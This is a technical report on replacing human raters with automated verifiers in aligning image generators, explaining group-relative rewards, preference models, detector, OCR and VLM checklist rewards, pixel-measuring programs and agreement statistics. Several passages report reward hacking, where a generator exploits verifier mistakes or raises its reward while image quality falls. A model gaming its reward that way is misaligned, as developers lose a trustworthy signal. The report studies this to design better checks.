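# When automated verifiers can replace human raters in aligning generative models

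## What do human raters do in alignment, and what would replace them?

Generative models produce images, text, speech or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. They first learn to imitate a very large body of existing material, but this alone does not make them do what people ask. An image generator at this stage may draw four cups when asked for three, misspell the word on a shop sign, or paint a hand with six fingers. Developers therefore train the model a second time, in a stage called post-training. In this report, "alignment" means using this second stage to bring the model's outputs closer to what people asked for and what they like.

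Post-training needs a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones. This signal used to come from human raters, who answer questions about one output or choose between two. It increasingly comes from verifiers, which are automatic procedures that decide whether an output meets a stated requirement. For example, an object detector can count the cups in an image, and optical character recognition (OCR) can read the text on a sign. Whether verifiers can replace raters depends on what the raters were doing. That is not obvious, because few raters judge outputs during training itself.

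### How a reward changes an image generator

An image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, and post-training makes use of that spread. In the method that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought to the current type of image generator, the model draws a group of images for one prompt. An evaluator gives each image a number, the reward. An update then makes the drawing steps behind the better images more probable and the steps behind the worse ones less probable. The update works with the *advantage*, which is the reward relative to the rest of the group:

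$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of image $i$ and $G$ is the number of images in the group. Suppose four images for the prompt "three cups" receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes images like the first more likely and images like the last less likely, while the middle two have no effect. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) explain in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* that this method is appealing because the group average replaces the separate "critic" network that older methods train to estimate how good a typical output would be.

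A generator of this type always produces the same picture from the same starting noise, so its steps have no usable probabilities for training to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh randomness at every step during training. They also subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model moves away from its starting version, so that training doesn't raise one score at the expense of everything else the model can draw.

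In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) infer from the formula that a model can learn from a group of images only through the ways they differ. If all 24 images in a group put the cup on the wrong side of the book, they all score the same on position, and that prompt does not push the model towards the right arrangement, though successes on other prompts may still help. The evaluator therefore has to tell apart 24 attempts by one model at one prompt, and an evaluator that ranks whole models correctly might still be poor at that.

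Whatever scores the outputs also has to work fast. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step. That is 1,152 images a step, and about 173,000 by step 150, the last one evaluated. No panel of raters could keep up, so human judgment normally enters the training loop indirectly.

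### How human choices become a reward

The usual vehicle is a preference model. Raters see two images for the same prompt and pick one. Developers collect many such choices and train a model to give every image a score $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{image 1 preferred to image 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the first image scores 2 and the second scores 1, the model predicts that people pick the first 73% of the time. If the gap is 3, it predicts 95%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the first image, and the scores shift a little; if the rater picked the second, the penalty is 1.31 and the scores shift further, in the other direction.

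Only the difference between two images' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The scale therefore has no threshold above which an image is correct, and when two images both ignore the prompt, one still ranks higher.

The best-known preference models differ mainly in whose choices they learned from. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used annotators hired through a labelling company. They rated images for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt. Over two months, they produced 136,892 compared pairs. For PickScore, *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a free web app to log more than half a million choices by people who had written the prompts themselves. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons. For the pairs labelled specifically for the project, 9 to 19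 annotators judged each pair, and every annotator had first matched professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

Hired raters judge on behalf of other people, as the Pick-a-Pic study illustrates. The PickScore model predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts (friends and colleagues of the researchers) and 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues do not conclude that the model understands pictures better than people do. The experts had not written the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted.

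Raters can also give absolute scores instead of choosing between two images. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one reward model on pairwise choices and another on absolute scores from 1 to 5. They adopted the second because the generator trained with it produced better textures and fewer artefacts. Their evidence is a set of sample images, so the advantage of absolute scores is far from settled, but the reasoning is sensible, because an absolute score records how good an image is rather than only which of two is better.

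### From pixel programs to live votes

The idea of dropping the learned scorer came from work on language models. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing the scorer with a function that checks the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives a fixed reward if it is right and zero if it is wrong. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model cannot trick a compiler, but that creative writing and open-ended dialogue have no equivalent check. A single image prompt often combines requirements that have a definite answer with others that don't, such as the number of cups and the mood of the room in "three cups in a melancholy kitchen".

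Evaluators for images therefore spread over a range. The table runs from the most mechanical to the most human.

| Evaluator | How it reaches a verdict | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Program over pixels | Finds patches of colour, measures their outlines and compares their positions | None |
| Detector or OCR with a rule | A detector marks the cup and the book, or OCR reads the sign; a fixed rule compares the result with the prompt | The detector or the text reader |
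| VQA checklist | A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, answers yes/no questions such as "Is the cup red?"; the reward is the share of "yes" | The VLM, and usually the language model that wrote the questions |
| Holistic judge | A VLM gives one overall verdict on an image or a pair | The VLM |
| Preference model | Gives a score that predicts which image people would choose | All of it, from human choices |
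| Live human votes | People see two images without the models' names and pick one | None |

(VQA stands for visual question answering.)

Only the first of the automatic evaluators contains no learned model, though the literature does not always make this distinction. In *BLIP3o-NEXT*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) divide rewards into "verifiable" and "model-based", and count as verifiable both OCR and GenEval, a set of prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions for which a detector scores the images. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) object that detectors and text readers are also learned models, and that a generator in training can exploit their mistakes. They are right, because even when the rule for comparing two boxes is exact, the detector only estimates where the boxes are. Zhang and Liu report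 a GenEval case in which the generator drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, the detector labelled it "teddy bear", and the image failed.

Li and colleagues' checks are Python functions that work directly on the pixels. To test "left of", for instance, a function compares the average horizontal positions of two groups of shapes and requires a minimum distance between them. This approach limits the images to eight colours, three shapes and plain backgrounds. For ordinary pictures, "verifiable" can only mean that a fixed rule is applied to the output of a perception system that can make mistakes.

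A preference model belongs near the other end. It is trained on human ratings, and developers can then use it to score new images as often as they like. It is not a verifier, because it tests no stated requirement. ImageReward expressed the hope of "a virtual evaluator free from dependence on humans", but a preference model still depends on the ratings people gave earlier. Ban and colleagues measured this dependence by running the same training recipe with preference models that had learned from different numbers of votes. They then had a VLM compare the results with the original generator. With 10,000 votes, the trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons; with the full set of more than five million, it won 64.2%. The ratings also become outdated. Ma and colleagues gathered new data partly because the existing collections compared images from generators that had since fallen behind.

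In practice, projects combine these categories. *Z-Image* (2025), which describes a generator from Alibaba, splits each prompt into its elements, has raters click on the ones that an image fails to satisfy, and trains a reward model to predict the share satisfied. The raters are in effect answering a checklist, and the reward model imitates their answers while the generator trains. Ban and colleagues use nearly the whole range in one project: a preference model, a checklist of 182,000 questions on 10,000 prompts, an OCR reward for one of their two generators, a holistic judge to pick the best saved version, and live votes at the end.

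### The four jobs of a rater

"Replacing human raters" can mean four different things, since raters do four jobs.

Human raters label training data. For *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), an annotation team scored six images per prompt from 1 to 5. The developers discarded the 3s, paired good images with bad ones, and trained the generator on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward during training. Part of this work is already automated. The Z-Image developers used VLMs to produce such pairs for text rendering and object counting, where an image is plainly right or wrong, but did not try this for aesthetics. People still verified and cleaned the VLM-produced pairs.

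The second job is to reward outputs during training, and the numbers above show that human raters stopped doing this long ago. The choice now is between verifiers, which check the image against a rule, and preference models, which learn from people's past choices. Chen and colleagues consider the design of the reward, rather than the learning algorithm, the central difficulty of the field.

Raters also evaluate finished models, and they still do so even when training uses automatic rewards. Ban and colleagues, the Z-Image team and the Qwen team all trained on automatic rewards, then submitted their models to public arenas. Visitors there choose between two images without knowing which model made each, and their votes are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. Ban and colleagues report a rise from 1133 to 1202 for one generator, and the Qwen team reports a rise of 78 points to 1193. Earlier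 attempts to automate evaluation went badly. The standard measure for years was FID, a statistic that compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones and ignores the prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues ranked nine generators by FID and by human preference, the correlation was −0.90, meaning that FID put the models in nearly the reverse of the order people preferred. PickScore reached +0.92 in the same test.

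The last job, which attracts the least attention, is to audit whether an evaluator measures what it should. Ban and colleagues use a language model to classify which prompts call for strict literal treatment. To test it, two of them labelled 400 prompts blind, and they agreed with the classifier on whether a prompt called for strict treatment in 89.5% of cases. Nobody audited the 182,000 checklist questions, which they list as a limitation. Auditing is the hardest of the four jobs to automate, because an automatic auditor would also need to be audited.

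### Four tests for a replacement

A verifier has to pass four tests before it can replace human raters in any of these jobs, and the importance of each test depends on the job.

*Agreement* is how often, or how closely, the verifier's results match human ratings of the same outputs. *Coverage* is the share of what people want from an output that the verifier tests. A verifier can easily have high agreement but low coverage. For example, an OCR check on a poster may match human readings of the text letter for letter without testing whether the poster is ugly.

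*Exploitability*, commonly called reward hacking, is how easily training can raise the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose or that damage it. High agreement with human raters does not protect against this, because researchers usually measure agreement on images that were not optimized to score well with that verifier. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator on a preference model alone, the reward kept climbing while image quality levelled off and then fell. Exploitability is the most important test for a verifier that rewards training, but matters much less for one that only labels a fixed set of pairs, which people can clean up afterwards.

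*Cost* covers the money, time and computation needed for each verdict, and the effort of building the verifier and checking its verdicts against people's. A verifier that takes few resources to run may still need a lot of human labour before anyone has reason to trust it.

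## How do the automatic checks work?

Every check has to determine what the prompt asks for, what the image contains, and whether the two match. The last step is usually simple arithmetic. Most errors occur earlier, when a learned model breaks the prompt into requirements or analyzes the image. The main types of checks differ in how much of this work they leave to learned models.

### Object detectors and fixed rules

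*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is the best-known check based on an object detector. A program generates its 553 prompts by filling templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]" with random choices. Because the program assembles the prompts, their requirements are known from the start and no model has to interpret the wording. The objects come from the 80 categories of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that the best detectors of the time were trained on.

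For the prompt "a photo of a red cup and a blue book", a detector called Mask2Former draws a box around each object it recognises in the image, traces the object's outline, and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1. The program keeps the detections above 0.3 and checks whether they include a cup and a book. To find the cup's colour, it crops the image to the cup's box, paints everything outside the outline grey, and passes the result to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP scores "a photo of a red cup", "a photo of a blue cup" and so on for each basic colour, and the program picks the colour in the highest-scoring caption. Without the cropping and the grey background, the colour verdicts on two-colour prompts matched those of human annotators hardly better than chance.

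For prompts about position, the program uses only the boxes. It compares their centres and counts one object as "left of" the other only if the centres are a minimum distance apart. This minimum grows with the size of the boxes. The image scores 1 if every requirement holds and 0 otherwise. The program also reports which requirement failed.

When an image contains several objects of one kind, Mask2Former tends to add many low-confidence boxes, so Ghosh and colleagues raised the confidence threshold to 0.9 for counting prompts. If the detector finds four giraffes with confidences of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.60, the program counts four at a threshold of 0.3 but three at 0.9. The count therefore depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose because it agreed best with human annotators.

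The detector was trained on photographs, so it does poorly on clip art, and it may draw one box around two overlapping giraffes. It recognises only the COCO categories, so it can count people but not their fingers. CLIP can misjudge the colour of an object with holes in it, because the detector's outline sometimes includes the background that shows through. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even with a perfect detector, the position rule would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the two boxes overlap too much. The paper also shows that newer generators can cause failures by drawing objects differently from the way they appear in COCO. Dining tables in COCO are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel, a 2025 generator, drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench and the image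 failed.

GenEval's scores have since drifted away from human judgments, and Kamath and colleagues propose replacing it with GenEval 2, which uses a VLM instead of the detector. The original pipeline is still used as a training reward, but usually with partial credit.

### Partial credit for a near miss

With an all-or-nothing score, a group in which every image has the wrong count has no effect on training. Liu and colleagues therefore reward counts in proportion:

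$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}$$

If a prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with three gets a reward of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and an image with two gets 0.5. For prompts about colour or position, an image gets part of the reward if the count is right and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

In *DualHeads* (Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues, 2026), each requested object earns a credit for its count and, only if the count is exact, another for its colour or position. The reward is the mean of these credits. If the prompt asks for a red cup and a blue book, and the image shows one red cup and one green book, the credit for the book's colour is 0 and the other three are 1. The reward is therefore 0.75, whereas GenEval's original score for the same image is 0.

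*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores a count as $e^{-|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}$ instead of giving proportional credit. The score depends only on how many objects the image is off by, regardless of how many the prompt requested.

| Asked | Drawn | All or nothing | Proportional | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
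| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.05 |

Training with advantages removes some of this difference. If a group contains only images with nine objects and images with ten, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, and both formulas give the same advantages. The advantages differ when a group contains several different counts. Suppose three images for "four giraffes" show four, three and two giraffes, and the count score is the whole reward. The proportional formula gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the image with three giraffes has no effect. The exponential formula gives about +1.36, −0.36 and −1.00, so training pushes the model away from three giraffes too.

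### From templates to free-form prompts

GenEval's rules work only for prompts that follow its templates. SpatialReward extends the approach to prompts in ordinary language by using more learned models. A VLM fine-tuned on about 100,000 examples first turns the prompt into a list of what must and must not appear. Detectors not limited to a fixed list of categories then look for the objects. CLIP again decides the colours. Another model estimates which way an object faces, and the check passes if the angle is within a set tolerance. A depth estimator ranks the objects from near to far.

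The score for lettering depends on both spelling and position. For each piece of text that OCR finds, the program multiplies how closely the text matches the requested words by the share of its box that lies inside the box of the object that should carry it. The highest product becomes the score. If a door should carry the word "OPEN", and OCR reads "OPEN" perfectly but only 60% of the word's box lies inside the door's box, that text scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

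In the last step, a VLM receives the requested relation, the boxes and the scores so far, reasons through them in writing, and gives a final score. Zhou and colleagues added this step because geometry alone can't distinguish some relations, such as "on" and "above". The total is the sum of these scores for everything the prompt requires, minus those for anything it rules out.

Zhou and colleagues call the result verifiable, which somewhat overstates it, because their formula for the total includes only the VLM's scores. An exact measurement by the detector therefore affects the reward only as far as the VLM makes use of it. The first step is also a weak point. If the model that breaks up the prompt leaves out a requirement, no later stage tests it, and an image that fails to meet it loses no reward.

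### Reading the text in an image

Text is easier to check than most things, because the prompt itself contains the exact letters, usually in quotation marks. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 training prompts that ask for a sign with a given text. OCR reads the sign, and a program computes the edit distance between the reading and the target, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The reward is

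$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of target}},\ 0\right)$$

If the prompt asks for "COFFEE" and the sign reads "COFEE", one of the six letters is missing, so the reward is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

Zhu and colleagues changed this rule to give an image the full reward of 1 if the target appears anywhere in the text that OCR finds. Their program joins all of that text into one string, converts it to lower case and removes the spaces before looking for the target. It uses the edit distance only if the target does not appear. The table compares the two rules for the target "COFFEE", ignoring case and spaces in both.

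| OCR reads | Edit distance | Distance rule | Substring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| COFEE | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| COFFEE SHOP | 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| COFFEE COFFEE | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| COFEE COFEE | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both rules mishandle a sign that prints "COFFEE" twice. The distance rule counts the second "COFFEE" as six errors, so the sign scores no higher than a blank one. It scores lower than the sign that misspells the word twice, because that sign has fewer surplus letters. The substring rule does not penalize the repetition, so training with it does not discourage a generator from repeating the word.

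The better rule depends on the prompt. The distance rule is closer to what people want for a plain sign, where extra text is a fault. The substring rule makes more sense for a café front with a menu in the window, because the menu's small print is part of the scene and the distance rule would count every letter of it as an error.

The learned model here is the text reader. If it misreads decorative lettering, a correct sign gets a lower score. If it returns a sign's two lines in the wrong order, the joined string no longer contains the target, and a correct sign fails the substring test. Even when the text is read correctly, neither rule tests whether the word is on the sign or in the sky. Zhu and colleagues also take only the first quoted passage as the target, so if a prompt puts a poster's title and date in separate quotation marks, the check would cover only the title.

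### Asking a model about the image

Checking with detectors and text readers requires a separate tool for each kind of requirement. A VLM can answer questions about almost anything, including objects seen from unusual angles, where box geometry fails. Kamath and colleagues say the field moved from detectors to visual question answering because of this flexibility. They also describe the two methods that shaped this approach, VQAScore and TIFA.

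VQAScore, from 2024, uses a single question. The VLM receives the image and the question "Does this image show" followed by the whole prompt, with an instruction to answer yes or no. A VLM computes a probability for every word it might produce next, and VQAScore takes the probability of "Yes" as the score:

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image, question})$$

If the VLM gives "Yes" a probability of 80%, the image scores 0.8. This is quick and works for any prompt. However, the VLM has to judge every requirement at once, and a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the count, the colour or the arrangement lowered it.

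TIFA, from 2023, breaks the prompt up. A language model writes a list of questions with the expected answers, the VLM answers them from the image, and the score is the share it answers as expected:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected answer}_i]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. TIFA locates the fault but discards the VLM's uncertainty, since an answer given with 51% confidence counts as much as one given with 99%. The language model that writes the questions can also miss part of a long prompt.

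Kamath and colleagues combined the two methods in Soft-TIFA, which belongs to GenEval 2. The benchmark has 800 prompts, again built from templates, and each contains three to ten "atoms", meaning single objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three pink pigs", for example, has three atoms. The templates also produce one question per atom, so no language model can leave anything out. For each question, Soft-TIFA takes the probability $p_i$ that the VLM gives to the right answer, and then averages these in one of two ways:

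$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{geometric mean} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

Suppose the VLM gives 0.95 to the presence of pigs, 0.90 to their being pink, and 0.30 to there being three. The arithmetic mean is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.72. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30, or about 0.64. If the VLM instead gives 0.01 to there being three, the arithmetic mean falls only to 0.62, but the geometric mean drops to 0.20. TIFA would give 0.67 in both cases, assuming the VLM answers with a number other than three.

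The arithmetic mean therefore estimates how many of the prompt's atoms are correct, while the geometric mean is closer to a measure of whether the whole prompt is correct. The geometric mean measures this less well as prompts get longer. If nine atoms score 0.95 and a tenth scores 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.85, because taking the tenth root reduces the effect of the one low score, but a person who requires every atom to be correct would reject the image.

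Soft-TIFA solves the problem of incomplete questions only for prompts that come from templates. The VLM can still misjudge the image, and Kamath and colleagues found that VLMs are stricter than people about verbs such as "chasing". Many systems rewrite a short prompt into a longer one before generating the image, so all these methods should check it against the original prompt, which is what the person asked for.

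### Questions that depend on each other

Real prompts don't come from templates, and they can be long. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 310 difficult prompts from a public arena, averaging about 430 words and 30 yes/no questions each. Many of these questions make sense only if the answer to an earlier one was yes. A plain checklist doesn't account for this, a problem that is harder to notice with short prompts.

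Suppose a prompt asks for a red cup with a gold rim to the left of a blue book, and the generator draws a red apple instead of the cup. A VLM asked "Is the cup red?" may well answer yes, because something red is where the cup should be. The dependency-aware checklist handles this by recording which questions depend on which. If an object is missing, every question about it fails automatically.

| Question | Depends on | VLM's answer | Plain checklist | Dependency-aware |
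|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cup? | | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Is the cup red? | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Does the cup have a gold rim? | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Is there a book? | | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is the book blue? | 4 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Is the cup left of the book? | 1 and 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| **Share of "yes"** | | | **0.67** | **0.33** |

An earlier method, DSG, introduced such dependency graphs for evaluating finished models. The Arena-T2I Hard project also uses them as a training reward. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes the questions and their dependencies once per prompt, and the program stores them so that only the VLM has to run during training. The program goes through the graph from the top and gives 0 to any question whose parent failed or that the VLM calls irrelevant. The reward is the number of remaining "yes" answers divided by the total number of questions about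 faithfulness, meaning whether the image contains what the prompt specifies.

Ban and colleagues say that skipping questions also saves calls to the VLM, but this holds only if the program sends each question separately. By default, they send the whole list in a single call, which is cheaper and slightly more accurate. The dependencies can then correct the score but can't save calls.

The rule can magnify the VLM's mistakes. If the VLM misses a cup that is in the image, perhaps because a curtain half hides it, the image loses all four points that involve the cup. With a plain checklist, it would lose points only for the questions the VLM answered wrongly. Errors about whether an object exists therefore affect the score more than errors about its details, and an object the prompt describes at length counts for more than one it mentions in passing, regardless of which matters more to the user.

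The score also depends on the question writer. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new questions for the same prompts, the scores of all 11 generators fell by 0.05 to 0.09, although none moved more than one place in the ranking. A score of 0.80 is therefore useful for comparing generators on the same questions, but it does not mean that an image satisfies 80% of the prompt.

### Programs that measure pixels

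All these checks depend on a learned model to look at the image. Li and colleagues avoid this in Verifiable Visual Rewards (VVR) by asking only for images simple enough for ordinary code to measure, such as coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background.

Random combinations of requirements can be impossible. "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" conflict, although any two of them are compatible. The program therefore starts from the picture and works back to the prompt:

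1. It places shapes with random colours, sizes and positions on a canvas.
2. It lists every statement from its library that is true of this scene. The library has 46 types, which cover colour and shape, number, position, size, and contact or enclosure.
3. It selects some of these statements as the requirements. Since the scene already satisfies all of them, at least one correct image exists.
4. It turns the requirements into a prompt with fixed phrases, one for each requirement.

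In one example, a scene with three cyan circles, two yellow squares and two pink triangles yields 24 true statements, such as "there are more circles than squares" and "the triangles are in one row". To test the verifier, the program draws the original scene and checks that the verifier accepts it. It then changes one requirement and checks that the verifier rejects the same picture.

The guarantee also means that a generator is wrong when it refuses a task as impossible. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image returned no image for 39 of the 720 hardest tasks. In one case, it objected that red squares could not be "in one column" and also "not all in the same row", but any vertical stack of squares meets both conditions.

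To score a generated image, the program first finds the shapes. It estimates the background from the pixels along the border and assigns the remaining strongly coloured pixels to eight fixed ranges of hue. This gives one mask per colour, a map of where that colour appears. After removing specks and filling small gaps, it groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into connected components, each a candidate object. It then classifies each candidate as a circle, square or triangle from measurements such as its width relative to its height and how much of its bounding box it fills.

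Each type of requirement has its own short function. The one for "group 1 is left of group 2" takes the gap between the groups' average horizontal positions:

$$\delta = \bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1$$

The check passes if $\delta$ is at least a margin $m$. It also returns partial credit, $\min(1, \max(0, \delta/m))$. With a margin of 24 pixels, a circle whose centre lies 18 pixels to the left of a square's centre fails the check but gets partial credit of 18/24 = 0.75.

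The function is exact, but someone had to decide what "left of" means. Suppose two circles sit at horizontal positions 100 and 300, and a square at 240. The circles' average position is 200, which is 40 pixels to the left of the square, so the check passes even though one circle is to the square's right. The library has a separate, stricter requirement called "all left of". Someone also had to decide what counts as "in the same row". The check allows the centres to differ in height by up to 55% of the largest object's size or 4% of the image's shorter side, whichever is greater.

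### Exact and dense scores

VVR combines the individual checks in two ways. The exact score multiplies all the pass-or-fail verdicts, so one failure makes it 0. Li and colleagues use it for evaluation. For training they use a dense score, which adds up the partial credits $q_a$ with fixed weights $w_a$ and multiplies the sum by a penalty factor $\psi$:

$$r_{\text{exact}} = \prod_a d_a \qquad\qquad r_{\text{dense}} = \psi \sum_a w_a\, q_a$$

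Here $d_a$ is 1 if requirement $a$ passes and 0 if it fails. For example, a prompt might ask for a purple circle below a yellow square. The objects carry a weight of 0.55, the relation 0.15, and the background and the absence of anything extra 0.30 together. If the generator draws both shapes perfectly but side by side, the weighted sum is 0.85, which is high for an image that gets the relation wrong. The penalty factor, which is 0.25 when the relation gets no credit, lowers the dense score to 0.21.

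| Position of the circle (margin 24 pixels) | Weighted sum | Penalty factor | Dense score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the square | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 12 pixels below | 0.925 | 0.625 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 24 pixels below or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dense score rises with every pixel an object moves in the right direction, whereas the first two images are equally bad under the exact score. Wrong counts and surplus objects lower the penalty factor in the same way, so it is hard for a generator to score well by meeting the easy requirements and neglecting the others.

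VVR can also misread an image because its thresholds are fixed. One generator drew a circle that shaded from purple into pink. The purple mask covered only the upper part, which the program classified as most like a triangle. Li and colleagues used 3,947 human decisions to set the program's boundaries, including where each colour name begins and ends, when two objects touch, and when one counts as larger than another. They left out absolute sizes such as "a large circle" because people's answers showed no stable boundary, so VVR judges size only by comparing one object with another.

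The method's main limit remains its narrow range of flat, plain scenes. Li and colleagues suggest adding more shapes, textures and kinds of object, each with its own program. Training on these scenes partly carries over to ordinary prompts, but the verifier can't score the results. For example, a giraffe has no single hue or fixed outline, so counting giraffes still requires a detector or a VLM.

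## How closely do the checks agree with people, and does the agreement last?

Detectors, text readers and VLMs all misread some images, so developers test a check by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same images. They often publish the result as a single percentage, and its meaning depends on how they calculated it.

### What an agreement figure measures

*Raw agreement* is the share of images on which the check and the raters give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how many of the images are correct. If 90 of 100 images are correct, a program that accepts every image agrees with people 90% of the time.

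*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the check and the raters accepted images at their usual rates but independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the program that accepts everything scores 0.

Researchers also compare the check's pass rate, the share of images it accepts, with people's pass rate. A useless check can have the same pass rate as people, because its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can cancel out. The table shows three hypothetical checks on 100 images, of which people accept 90.

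| Check | Good images rejected | Bad images accepted | Raw agreement | Kappa | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| Errors cancel out | 10 | 10 | 80% | −0.11 | 90% |
| Too strict | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.62 | 80% |

The check whose errors cancel out has exactly the right pass rate but accepts all ten bad images. The strict check is the most useful because it rejects all ten, even though its pass rate is wrong.

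For checks that return a score instead of a verdict, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.2 to every score would inflate the average by 0.2 without changing the AUROC.

The order of the scores matters most for training, because the advantage subtracts the group's mean and so removes any error that raises all scores equally. But the pass rate must be accurate if it is used to report how often a finished model succeeds.

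### GenEval's agreement in 2023

The checks' agreement with people can be compared with how often people agree with one another. When Kamath and colleagues asked three raters whether an image matched its GenEval prompt, all three gave the same answer in 85.1% of cases. When three people split on a yes/no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so two raters agreed on average on about 90% of the images (85.1 + 14.9/3).

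Ghosh and colleagues tested the original GenEval check on 1,200 images, 400 from each of two generators and 400 retrieved from the web. Five annotators judged every image. The check agreed with an annotator 83% of the time, only slightly less often than two annotators agreed with each other (88%). On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the check matched them 91% of the time.

CLIPScore, an older score for how well a caption fits an image, reached 80% agreement once the researchers had tuned its threshold for each task, which makes the detector's overall figure less impressive than it sounds. The detector did better mainly on harder tasks, especially counting, where it led by 22 points. For prompts that asked for a single object, GenEval's kappa was about 0 because nearly all of those images were correct, and the few rejections were unlikely to match people's.

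GenEval gave lower scores than human annotators did. Its score was 50% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 57% from annotators, and 61% for the IF-XL generator, compared with 72%.

### The gap with newer generators

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released over about three years. They generated one image per prompt and, for the six newer models, a second set from longer, rewritten prompts. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table shows the results for the original prompts. Its last column relates to a calculation explained below.

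| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | Gap from a fixed 17% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
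| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

GenEval's scores differ from people's by about 3 points or less for the two oldest generators, but by 17.7 points for Gemini. That gap is much larger than the 2 or 3 points that papers often present as progress on GenEval. The errors also put Gemini below Bagel, while people rate it higher. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, so the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement in these generators.

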